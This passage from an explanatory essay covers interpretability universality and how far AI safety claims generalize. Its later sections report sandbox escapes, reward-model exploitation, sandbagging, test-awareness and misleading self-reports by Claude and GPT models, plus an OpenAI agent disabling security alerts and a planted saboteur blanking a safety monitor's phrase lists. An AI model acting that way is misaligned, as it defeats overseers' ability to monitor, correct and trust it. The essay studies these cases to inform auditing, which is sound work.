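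Any two curves that start low and end high will correlate to some extent, but a difference in timing lowers the correlation. If one network scores 0 at the first 11 checkpoints and 1 at the last five, and another makes the same jump one checkpoint later, their correlation is only 0.86. An average of 0.99 therefore means that networks of the same size trained from different seeds changed at nearly the same checkpoints. However, each early checkpoint comes after about twice as much training as the one before, so smaller differences in timing could have gone unnoticed.

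The heads were less consistent in position. In the smallest model, which has six layers, the strongest ones tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Their depth varied more between model sizes, with some tendency towards the middle layers.

Trott measured which tokens the heads attend to but did not remove the heads to test what they do. Trott also chose previous-token heads because they are simple and useful enough to turn up almost anywhere. The result is good evidence about mechanisms of that kind, but it doesn't show how often less obvious ones recur.

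Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, examined every head instead of one type. They trained small language models in 26 configurations, using 50 seeds for each configuration with two, four or eight layers and five for each with 12 layers. They gave the models the same 100 prompts and recorded every head's table of attention shares. To measure a head's stability, they found the most similar table in the same layer of each other seed's model and averaged those similarities.

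In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The other configurations followed the same pattern, and the dip in the middle layers was larger in deeper models. Letting a head match one in any layer raised the scores only slightly, and the best match for most heads was still at a similar depth.

It is hard to say how different two heads with a similarity of 0.70 are. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, which they attribute to more varied interactions between tokens. Part of the fall comes from the measure itself. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention is the same in every head. If one head always attends to the current token and another to the previous one, their cosine similarity is 1/5 on a five-token prompt and 1/50 on a 50-token prompt, even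 though their attention differs at every token after the first in both prompts.

Training with weight decay, which discourages large weights, also made the heads of deeper models clearly more stable and hardly changed how well they predicted text. Two developers could therefore train models that perform about equally well but whose circuits recur to different degrees.

A head that forms in only one seed can still be a real part of how that network works. Bali and colleagues warn that circuits nobody has checked in other instances may be "stochastic artifacts", but their results suggest that such heads can matter. In later layers, the less stable heads tended to be more important to the model's predictions, although the correlations were small and noisy.

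The team also compared the *residual stream*, the running total that each layer reads from and adds its output to. It appeared more stable than the heads, which might explain how models with different heads produce similar text. The team measured the stream's stability with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether the same pairs of inputs have similar representations in both networks. CKA scores and the heads' stability scores are on different scales, so we can't use them to tell how much more stable the residual stream is.

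### Features in a Transformer and a Mamba

GPT-2 and Pythia are both Transformers, a design that uses attention heads. Mamba is a different design that has no attention heads. It keeps a running summary of the text, called a state, and updates it at each token. Researchers cannot match heads between the two designs, but they can check whether a Transformer and a Mamba model represent the same features.

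In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared a 12-layer Pythia with a 24-layer Mamba of similar size, trained on the same text. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on each layer of each model and recorded when each feature was active over a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it.

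The search covers nearly 590,000 Mamba entries, so it would find some correlation even if the models had nothing in common. The team therefore ran three more comparisons to help interpret the result.

| What they compared Pythia's features with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A new autoencoder trained on the same Pythia | 0.806 |
| A Pythia trained with a different seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
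| Random features | below 0.2 |

A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement. Retraining the autoencoder on the same model lowers the average score by 0.194. Changing the model's seed lowers it by a further 0.081, and changing the design lowers it by another 0.044. These drops suggest that much of the apparent difference between the models comes from the autoencoders, though they don't separate the causes exactly. For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the best match in Mamba was about as good as the best match in the other Pythia.

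The features that matched best, with correlations close to 1, were usually simple ones that responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. For features with a broader theme, the best correlations were mostly between 0.3 and 0.8. For example, two features might both respond to the titles of creative works, but one most strongly to books and the other to songs. A low correlation can therefore mean either that the features are different or that they share a theme but differ in emphasis. Wang and colleagues had no reliable way to tell these cases apart, so they could not identify any feature that belonged to only one of the designs.

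Matching activity also doesn't show that two features do the same job, as the example of fur and dogs illustrates. In another comparison of Mamba and Transformer circuits, *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.78 for activity but only 0.23 for function.

Wang and colleagues therefore traced one circuit directly. Mamba, like Transformers, can continue repeated phrases. To find the parts responsible, the team replaced internal values with values from a slightly different text. Changing the state in layer 17 lowered the score for the right answer the most. Information about the earlier phrase entered that state through a component that blends each token with the few before it. In the "Anna Petrov" example, this component combines "Anna" and "Petrov", and the state keeps the pair until "Anna" appears again.

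Both models thus store a token together with the one before it and look up the pair later. They use different parts to do this, and Mamba stores the pair one token late, when it reads the token after "Petrov". Wang and colleagues do not know the reason for this delay. The result is a clear case of weak universality, although it concerns one circuit and the team had no numerical measure of how similar the two versions were.

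Two Transformers from different developers can also have some important parts in different layers, even when the relations between their circuits are mostly the same. *Beyond Patching* (2026) measured how similar the circuits for different tasks are to one another within GPT-2 small and within a Pythia model of similar size. The tasks fell into almost the same groups in both models: two tasks about comparing numbers, three on subject-verb agreement, two on recalling facts and two on gendered references. A task about people's professions joined the gender group in GPT-2 small but stood alone in Pythia. The heads that serve tasks in every group were in the early layers of GPT-2 small but in the middle-to-late layers of Pythia. The groups were also less distinct in Pythia, where similarity within a group peaked at about 0.4, compared with 0.6 in GPT-2 small.

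### The same features in a rotated space

Wang and colleagues compared when features are active and ignored their directions. A simple example explains why directions can mislead.

Suppose network A uses the direction (1, 0) in a two-dimensional space to represent that a text is in French. Network B is the same except that it stores everything rotated by 60 degrees, and its later layers read from the rotated positions. The French direction in B is (cos 60°, sin 60°), or about (0.5, 0.87). The cosine between the two directions is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.87 = 0.5, which looks like a weak match.

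Both networks process a text for which A's activity is (2, 1). The strength along A's French direction is 2. B's activity is the same point rotated by 60 degrees, about (0.13, 2.23). The strength along B's own French direction is 0.5 × 0.13 + 0.87 × 2.23, which is also 2, so the two networks give the same output. A researcher who measured B's activity along A's direction would get 0.13 and conclude that the text was hardly French. Rotating B's activity back by 60 degrees before measuring it would give the correct strength of 2.

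Two copies of a language model trained from different seeds could easily differ in this way, because their starting weights are random and little in the design ties a feature to a particular direction in the residual stream. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random rotation leaves almost every direction nearly perpendicular to where it started.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, looked for such rotations in nine seeds of a small Pythia with a 512-dimensional residual stream. McCann trained an autoencoder on one seed and used it to reconstruct the activity of another, scoring a perfect reconstruction as 1 and always guessing the average activity as 0. In the deeper layers, the scores were below 0. McCann then used one batch of text to find the rotation that best aligned the two seeds' activity. After rotation, the scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

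The rotations looked random. By one standard measure, a random rotation of this space is expected to be √(2 × 512) = 32 away from no rotation, and McCann's rotations averaged 31.99.

McCann concludes that networks trained from different seeds compute the same function in rotated coordinates, but other results in the study give this less support. In a much smaller network that McCann also examined, random noise with the same average and correlations as real activity had reconstruction scores between 0.94 and 0.98. An autoencoder can apparently reconstruct almost any data that matches on those two properties, so a high score after rotation does not prove that the networks' features match.

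A more direct test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both seeds. In Pythia, the average correlation rose from almost nothing before rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, so rotation accounts for part of the difference between seeds, but a lot remains. The smaller network's seeds behaved almost identically, but McCann failed to align their weights, even after allowing for rotations and reordered parts. The effects of removing each component from one seed predicted the effects in the others with correlations of only 0.52 to 0.69, so the seeds divided the computation differently among their components.

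One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. When McCann trained a separate dictionary on each Pythia seed, the directions matched across seeds with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 in most layers, without any rotation applied. If one seed's space were a random rotation of the other's, the best match for a typical direction should have a cosine below 0.2. McCann treats the high figure as a misleading measure, but it still needs an explanation. One possibility is that the dictionaries started from the same random directions and moved little during training. In a post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann asks for scrutiny of the claim that the rotations are random and notes that the account is untested on models with 10 billion weights or more.

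### How much alignment to allow

As in the rotation example, anyone comparing two networks must choose which differences between them to ignore. Swapping two neurons along with their weights leaves a network's behaviour unchanged, so the numbering of neurons is arbitrary, and comparing neuron 5 in one network with neuron 5 in another will usually find no match. Matching neurons in any order allows for such swaps. Permitting rotations allows for more differences, and permitting any mixture of stretching and rotating allows for still more.

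A researcher who can transform one network's activations freely enough can make almost any two networks look alike. A rotation in 512 dimensions has 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 adjustable numbers. A reasonable rule is to allow only transformations that the network's later layers could compensate for without changing its output. Researchers can then test the alignment on text they did not use to find it, and try the same procedure on an untrained network as a control.

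Whether two networks are the same inside therefore depends on whether the researcher compares function or configuration, and on which alignment the researcher allows. Networks A and B match completely in function. They also match completely in configuration if the researcher allows rotation, but not otherwise.

### Which inputs networks treat as alike

Researchers can avoid choosing a rotation by comparing the distances between inputs within each network, which rotation leaves unchanged. Two networks that both place a photograph of a wolf closer to a dog than to a teapot are alike in that respect, even if they use different directions.

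Much of this work tests the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. Similarity scores rose as models grew, which supported the hypothesis.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons why similarity scores can rise with network size even if the networks aren't converging. First, for measures such as CKA, the score that two unrelated networks get by chance grows roughly in proportion to their width (the number of dimensions) divided by the number of inputs. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and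 two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models have more chances of a high score.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that, for example, each picture went with the wrong caption. They repeated the whole comparison many times on shuffled inputs and found the score c that chance rarely exceeds. The corrected score is

(observed score − c) / (1 − c),

or zero if the observed score is below c. With an observed score of 0.40 and a c of 0.30, the corrected score is 0.10/0.70, or about 0.14.

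After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared in measures that use all the distances at once, but it remained in a measure based on nearest neighbours. If a picture's ten nearest neighbours in one model include four of its ten nearest in another, that picture scores 0.4. With 1,000 pictures, the score expected by chance is 10/999, or about 0.01. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are close to which, but not on how far apart they are.

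*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that this comparison changed two things at once. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the other measures are global and use them. To separate the two, the paper introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it connects all the items using the shortest possible total length of links, then counts how many links two models share. Agreement on this measure also survived the correction and generally grew with model size. When the distances had to agree as well, convergence weakened both locally and globally.

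That last result depends on how strict the requirement is. At the middle of the three highlighted settings, a 1% difference in distance reduces the credit for a shared link to 37%, so models with fairly similar distances could still fail the test. But the two teams agree on the more important point that as models get larger, they become more alike in which things they represent as related.

This agreement is only weak evidence that networks share circuits. Two networks could both place wolves near dogs while calculating this in quite different ways. The shared dimensions in the untrained vision networks suggest that some similarity also comes from the inputs themselves. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* (2026) found moderate similarity between designs even on tasks where every model did little better than guessing, so that similarity could not have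 come from a shared working solution.

### Which mechanisms recur

The evidence supports weak universality for simple mechanisms that help with almost any input of a given kind. Researchers have found curve detectors, features for single tokens, previous-token heads and induction circuits in many separately trained networks. Induction is the strongest case because it recurs even in an architecture where it has to be built from different parts. There is good reason to look for mechanisms like these in a new model, but researchers still have to locate each one and check what it does.

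Strong universality is false if it requires the same heads, directions or weights, since even two copies of a model trained from different seeds can differ in all of these. A version that allows for renumbering and rotation is more plausible and probably holds for many simple features. The evidence is mixed for features with broader themes, partly because even autoencoders retrained on a single model find different features. Attention heads in the middle layers of deep models are the clearest example of variation between seeds.

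Most of these experiments used language models with fewer than 500 million weights, and the largest pair in which Wang and colleagues matched features had 2.8 billion each. Researchers also tended to choose mechanisms they expected to recur. So nobody knows what share of the mechanisms in a large modern model would reappear if its developer trained it again, and the experiments give no direct evidence about rare or complicated ones.

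## Safety claims about the model being examined

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to understand that model, regardless of how many of its mechanisms would reappear if the company trained it again. Safety claims differ in how far they generalize beyond the experiments that support them. The table lists them from narrowest to widest.

| What the claim covers | Example | What has to hold besides the measurements |
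|---|---|---|
| This model, on inputs already tested | "The model hid what it did in this session" | The method reads this model correctly |
| This model, on all inputs it will meet | "The model does not sabotage its users' code" | The tested inputs represent the others |
| This model after fine-tuning or an update | "The updated model still does not" | The change left the finding intact |
| The next model from the same recipe | "The next version will not either" | Training produces the same result again |
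| All models of a kind | "Language models trained this way never do" | Training does so in every model of the kind |

Universality concerns separately trained networks, so a claim about one model, or about an altered copy of it, does not have to assume universality. The claim can still depend on universality if researchers examine the model with a detector they fitted to another one.

### What a model did on tested inputs

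Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published several findings of the narrowest kind. Some come from *natural language autoencoders*, which turn a model's activations into a written description. Training favours descriptions that contain enough information to rebuild the activations. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the descriptions of its activations were about how to avoid detection. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the descriptions helped researchers find training data that caused the fault. The finding about cheating concerns one episode in one model. The finding about languages also explains why training produced a fault, and retraining without the suspect data would be the most direct way to confirm it.

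When developers release a new model, they usually publish a *system card*, a report on its abilities and risks. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, hugobowne's unofficial summary of the card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic also studied attempts by earlier versions of the model to cover up wrongdoing. In one, features for backdoors, software vulnerabilities and malware were active while the model exploited a trick that it called "sneaky". The summary also reports that features for positive emotions rose from 0.25 to 0.6 standard deviations above a baseline over the five actions before a destructive command. If both sets of values follow bell curves of equal width, a value from just before a destructive command would exceed a baseline value only about 66% of the time, so these features alone would be a poor warning sign.

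Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 states that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. An active feature for rule-breaking is evidence that the network represents an action as breaking a rule. To find out whether that representation affects what the model does, researchers have to change it and run the model again. They can do this in Mythos 5 itself, and the result would hold for that model even if every other model broke rules without such a feature.

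### Inputs nobody has tried

A decision to release a model depends on how the model will behave on untested inputs, because there are far too many inputs to test them all. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three partial substitutes for exhaustive testing: fixed sets of tasks, monitoring during training and real use, and AI agents that search for failures. Each can miss something. For example, one OpenAI agent disabled security alerts because it took an instruction not to send Slack messages to cover monitoring notifications, a misunderstanding that a fixed set of tasks could easily have left out.

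In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to contain the model. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and the model could complete most tasks only by escaping it. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

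If the scenarios were a random sample, the standard error for Mythos 5.2 would be √(0.031 × 0.969/1,800), or about 0.4 percentage points. So the test shows a large improvement over Mythos 5.1 but no clear difference from Opus 5.5. But the standard error applies only to scenarios like these, and most users do not set tasks that require an escape.

Models may also recognise when they are being tested. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 remarked more often than other recent Claude models that they might be in a test, which Anthropic says makes it harder to predict how they will behave outside tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes a similar result from OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The newer model scored about the same on most tests of whether it behaves as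 intended, but it more often left out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

In one study, OpenAI examined models that often reason about how someone will grade them, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is surprising, because one would expect models to behave better when they recognise a test. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they gave inaccurate rates of misbehaviour.

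Researchers can reduce this problem by making the test inputs more like real ones. OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue from the same point. For tasks that use software tools, a second language model simulates the tools' replies, though mistakes in the simulation can still reveal that it is a test. Running the same tests on other networks would not settle whether the test inputs represent real ones.

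### Audits of models with planted traits

Auditors looking for a hidden trait rarely learn whether they missed one. Researchers therefore stage *auditing games*, in which they plant a trait in a model and ask other people to find it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes one that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran that year. Language models are often trained using a second network, called a *reward model*, that scores their answers. Reward models have known biases; one might give long answers more credit than they deserve. In this game, one group trained a language model to exploit such biases and keep this objective secret. Teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model through its behaviour, internal activity and training data.

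Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (2026), which compares auditing tools on many models with planted behaviours. The team without access to the training data failed. The successful teams reached a correct conclusion about this model without needing to know whether any other model had such an objective. Because all four teams examined the same model, their success rate indicates how hard that objective was to find, but does not show what share of hidden objectives such teams would find.

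Anthropic has also tested a short version of the audit that it runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extra training on Anthropic's internal knowledge. They told it to sabotage Anthropic's work, removed the instruction and the model's private reasoning from the records of what it did, and trained new models on the rest. They made three saboteurs this way, two from an instruction to sabotage subtly and one from an instruction to do as much damage as possible. They did not train any of the three to hide from auditors.

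An auditing program gave one saboteur the task of repairing a safety monitor that kept crashing. The saboteur emptied the monitor's lists of suspicious phrases, after which the monitor ran without crashing but detected nothing.

The audit covered the three saboteurs and two harmless models. The program generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions, and a human auditor had two hours to judge the results. The auditor classified all five models correctly, estimating the probability of being a saboteur at more than 97% for each saboteur and less than 50% for each harmless model.

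The program's own reports and average scores exposed only the most destructive saboteur. The program had flagged sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but the evidence was lost in the summaries. For example, a hypothetical saboteur that scores 10 for misbehaviour in ten transcripts and 1 in the other 1,990 averages 1.045. A harmless but erratic model that scores 2 in a tenth of its transcripts and 1 in the rest averages 1.1, so it looks worse. The human auditor succeeded by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

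The auditor still missed some evidence. One saboteur, given only the words "The next time I'm deployed," completed the sentence with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors, but nobody tried that prompt during the game.

### When an audit finds nothing

The statement "we found no hidden objective" depends on how likely the audit was to find one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous trait, and that the audit raises a false alarm for 5% of models without it. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the trait is present is

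0.10 × (1 − s) / [0.10 × (1 − s) + 0.90 × 0.95],

where s is the audit's *sensitivity*, the probability that it detects the trait in a model that has it. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Sensitivity | Calculation | Chance that the trait is present after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.020 / (0.020 + 0.855) | 2.3% |
| 30% | 0.070 / (0.070 + 0.855) | 7.6% |
| 5% | 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.855) | 10% |

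At 30% sensitivity, a clean result hardly changes the estimate. At 5%, the audit is as likely to raise an alarm about a harmless model as about a dangerous one, so a clean result doesn't change the estimate at all. The false-alarm rate matters little after a clean result. At 80% sensitivity, lowering it to zero would only change the chance of the trait from 2.3% to 2.2%. The rate matters much more after an alarm, which at the same sensitivity raises the chance of the trait from 10% to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.045), or 64%. Researchers need harmless models or other control networks to learn how far to trust an alarm.

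Testing an audit on a few planted traits gives only a rough estimate of its sensitivity. Anthropic's human auditor caught all three saboteurs, but an audit with a true sensitivity of 37% would do that about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). In the invented example, a sensitivity of 37% would leave a 6.9% chance that the trait is present. These saboteurs also did not try to hide, so the result gives little idea of how often the auditor would catch one that did.

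Researchers who measure a method's sensitivity on one model and rely on that figure when auditing another must assume that the method would work about as well on the second. This is a weaker assumption than that the two models share circuits. Similarly, someone can test a metal detector by burying coins in one field and counting how many it finds, then use it to search another field. The test is informative if the soil is similar, even if the coins lie in different places in the two fields.

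How similar the models must be inside depends on the method used to examine them. An auditor who reads transcripts can detect a trait only if it shows in what the model writes, but it doesn't matter where the network stores it. A sparse autoencoder trained separately on each model can detect the trait only if the trait produces activity that the autoencoder's dictionary can capture, but the directions may differ between models. If a detector measures activity along a direction copied from another model, both models must represent the trait in the same direction, or researchers must know how to align their representations. A safety claim based on that detector therefore assumes a form of universality, even though the claim is about a single model.

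The weaker assumption can fail too. A trait that developers planted with a few days of extra training may be easier to find than one that grew over a long training run. A model that recognises tests may also behave better under audit than the older models on which researchers measured the audit's sensitivity. A partial remedy is to plant the trait in a copy of the model under study, as Treutlein and colleagues did with their version of Sonnet 4.5. Researchers also have to measure sensitivity for each kind of trait. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a separate game with five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. *AuditBench* varies both the planted behaviour and how hard it is to uncover.

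Anthropic's early assessments of Mythos Preview were reassuring but had limited sensitivity. Before staff could use the model as an agent, Anthropic spent 24 hours on about a dozen parallel assessments and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. hugobowne's *Section 4a*, another unofficial summary of the card, notes that these assessments missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged later. The finding about goals may still be correct, since a model can behave recklessly without pursuing a hidden aim, but it deserves less trust than if the same assessments had caught the reckless behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise acknowledges, in a note added six days after publication, that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in some settings.

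### Who can look inside

The case for studying one network assumes that researchers have full access to it. Anyone can get full access to a model with downloadable weights, but outsiders usually have much less access to a model that a company keeps on its own servers. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an *API*, a connection that accepts prompts and returns the model's output. OpenAI also let METR see the model's unedited written reasoning, and had to approve METR's report before publication. Evaluators with this access can repeat prompts, but they cannot record a neuron's activity or switch the neuron off.

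*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

In November 2026, OpenAI made agreements with four outside organisations that will work inside the company as *embedded assessors*. Mowshowitz quotes the terms of the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi).

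| Organisation | What it will examine | Access described |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and saved training stages, relevant training data, monitoring systems |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Samples from saved stages of that run, records of training, tests and monitoring |
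| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the models' internal activity | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Goodfire's task is the closest to the research discussed here, and its terms are the vaguest. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that nobody has defined "deep access". IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report, says that this access includes signals from inside models during training. Goodfire will publish some findings, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Outsiders checking a claim about a circuit in one of these models will therefore depend largely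 on what OpenAI and Goodfire choose to release.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes and no access to internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

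Even access to weights and activations may not be enough. In the audit by Marks and colleagues, success depended heavily on samples of the training data, which nobody can recover directly from the weights. Apollo's terms include such data, but an outsider who downloads a model's weights often gets none.

Private weights also make it harder for laboratories to build on one another's work, because they can all study the same network only if its owner shares the weights. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a public model with the same kind of hidden objective as the model Marks and colleagues used. Other researchers can test their tools on it, but what they learn about its circuits applies to the original only if the two models are similar inside.

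### After fine-tuning or an update

A finding applies to one set of weights, and a product's name doesn't reliably show which weights are in use. Anthropic tested the behaviour of Claude Mythos 5 and applied the result to Claude Fable 5 because the underlying model is the same. That inference doesn't depend on universality, since there is only one network. But when Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead if the request is about cybersecurity, and Opus 5 answers if it is about biology, so an account of Fable 5.2's circuits does not cover those answers.

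Outside evaluators can also test different weights from those released to the public. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (thezvi) that METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, and that this early version was better at AI research than the released one. Applying METR's results to the released model requires knowing what changed between the two versions.

Developers often adapt a finished model by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. This produces a new model instance, but because training starts from the old weights, researchers can look for the same attention head under the same number, without the matching and rotation that separately trained networks may require. They can then repeat an old measurement instead of assuming that the finding still holds. If switching off a head lowered the score for "are" by 1.2 before fine-tuning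 and by 0.3 afterwards, the head's effect on this prompt has shrunk.

Without a new measurement, the assumption is risky. The two harmless models in Anthropic's audit had extra training only on internal company knowledge and, for one of them, documents derived from a version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Both still showed significantly more misaligned behaviour than the released Sonnet 4.5. If they had behaved as well as the released model, the program's average scores would have exposed all three saboteurs.

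The saboteurs show how narrow a change can be. Their scores on tests of general ability, such as science questions, did not differ significantly from those of the harmless models. On records of ordinary users' coding sessions, the two subtle saboteurs committed blatant sabotage less than 1% of the time. Someone who retested only general abilities after an update would have missed the sabotage. It seems sensible to concentrate retests on inputs like those in the new training data, but also to include other inputs, because fine-tuning on a narrow task led to broader misbehaviour in earlier studies cited in *AuditBench*. These experiments measured behaviour, so they do not show whether circuits found before fine-tuning were still there afterwards.

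Developers also carry safety arguments from one release to the next. Anthropic assessed the risk from Mythos 5.2's own behaviour by listing what had changed since earlier models. It judged that new abilities had weakened several supporting claims but left five of the main ones unchanged, and that the risk was still low. Mowshowitz broadly agrees with the conclusion but worries that a series of small changes, each dismissed in turn, could leave developers relying on an argument that is no longer true. Anthropic has both models, so it can guard against this by repeating the original tests on the new one.

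## Safety claims about models not yet trained

Anthropic could repeat its old tests on Mythos 5.2 because the model already existed. A company deciding whether to train its next model has nothing to test. The main argument that safety work needs universality starts from this difficulty. It has three premises:

1. Some safety decisions depend on claims about future models.
2. Nobody can examine those models yet.
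3. A finding about existing models applies to a future model only if the same mechanisms recur in it.

If all three are true, researchers who want to inform those decisions need universality, at least for the mechanisms that matter to safety.

The argument reflects a worry that Olah and colleagues raised. They write that without universality, researchers would have to pick a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". They also allow for intermediate cases, in which some lessons carry over and researchers must learn others from scratch.

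Researchers often take apart small networks because they can understand them in detail. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that if universality holds, the findings will carry over to the leading models that people use. If it fails, they recommend shifting effort to automated methods that work on the leading models directly.

In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote about yearly changes, but companies now replace their models much faster. According to 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. By then, Anthropic had released eight flagship models that year and OpenAI had released six. Mark Sullivan (2026), in *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, points out that many of these releases are cheaper or more specialised versions of earlier flagships, and that the time between wholly new flagships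 hardly changed during the year. The number of releases therefore overstates how often researchers would have to start again, but even the pace of wholly new flagships leaves them only months with each model.

### Examining each model once it exists

The second premise stops being true once developers finish training a model. Researchers could then study the new model directly, without assuming that it resembles the old one, but nobody could analyse every new model by hand. Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons and said that they had only begun to understand a single vision model. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released between January and 18 November 2026, or about one a week.

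Software might find a model's circuits instead. Trott replies that scientists would still want a theory of how models resemble one another. This does not defend the second premise, because someone who can find the circuits in a finished model can make a decision about that model without such a theory.

A stronger reply is that automated methods are not yet good enough. The simplest measurements take little computing power. Trott ran the whole Pythia experiment on a single 2022 laptop. But those models were small, and recording which tokens attention heads attend to is much easier than working out what a whole network does.

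Reliability is the more serious problem. When researchers resampled the prompts and repeated an automatic search for a circuit in the same small model, the circuits they found shared only about half their connections. An automatic test of feature descriptions gave high scores to features from a network with random weights. Anthropic's auditing program produced the evidence that exposed three saboteurs, but its average scores pointed to only one of them. Researchers can catch such errors by repeating searches, running the method on control networks and reading the transcripts themselves. These checks make automation slower and more expensive, but they don't require the next model to share circuits with the previous one.

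### Decisions that come too early

Even perfect automation would come too late for some decisions, because it needs a network to work on.

| Decision | What researchers can examine at the time |
|---|---|
| Whether to train a new model | Earlier models |
| Which training method to use | Earlier models and small trial models |
| Whether to continue a training run | Saved copies of the unfinished model |
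| Whether staff may use the model | The finished model or a late copy |
| Whether to release the model | The finished model |

A copy of a model saved midway through training is only a partial guide to the finished model. The main permutation network that Chughtai and colleagues studied learned one of its two representations long after the other, so anyone who examined an early copy would have missed the second one.

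Staff often use a model long before the public can. Jordamøn (2026), in *The February Model Blitz*, notes that OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as instrumental in creating itself. By August 2026, according to 新智元, Claude models were leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. An examination just before release misses this period of internal use. AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026) reports that a US executive order of June 2026 allows developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before a release. Government testers could find a serious fault, but the company's staff might already have relied on the model for weeks. Developers can avoid this by examining a model before staff use it. The model already exists at that point, so the obstacle is the developer's schedule.

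The second premise is therefore true mainly of the first two decisions in the table. Developers must choose a training method before they can see what it produces. Training the model in a secure environment limits the damage from a bad choice, whatever circuits form, but it does not help them choose between methods. For that, they must predict something about models that do not exist yet, so the first premise is true as well.

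### The extrapolator's circle

The third premise raises a problem that medical researchers have faced for much longer: how to predict a substance's effects in people from tests on animals. *Extrapolation* means applying a causal finding from a system that researchers have studied to one they have not.

LaFollette and Shanks (1995), in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, argue that an animal can stand in for humans in such a test only if the two have "no causally relevant disanalogies". An animal's body can do the same job as a human's and still fail this condition. Pigs, rats and humans can all clear the toxic chemical phenol from their bodies by attaching another substance to it. Pigs attach glucuronic acid to about 95% of the phenol. Humans use glucuronic acid for only 12% and sulphate for 80%, while rats use the two almost equally. A researcher who saw only that all three species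 get rid of phenol would miss this difference.

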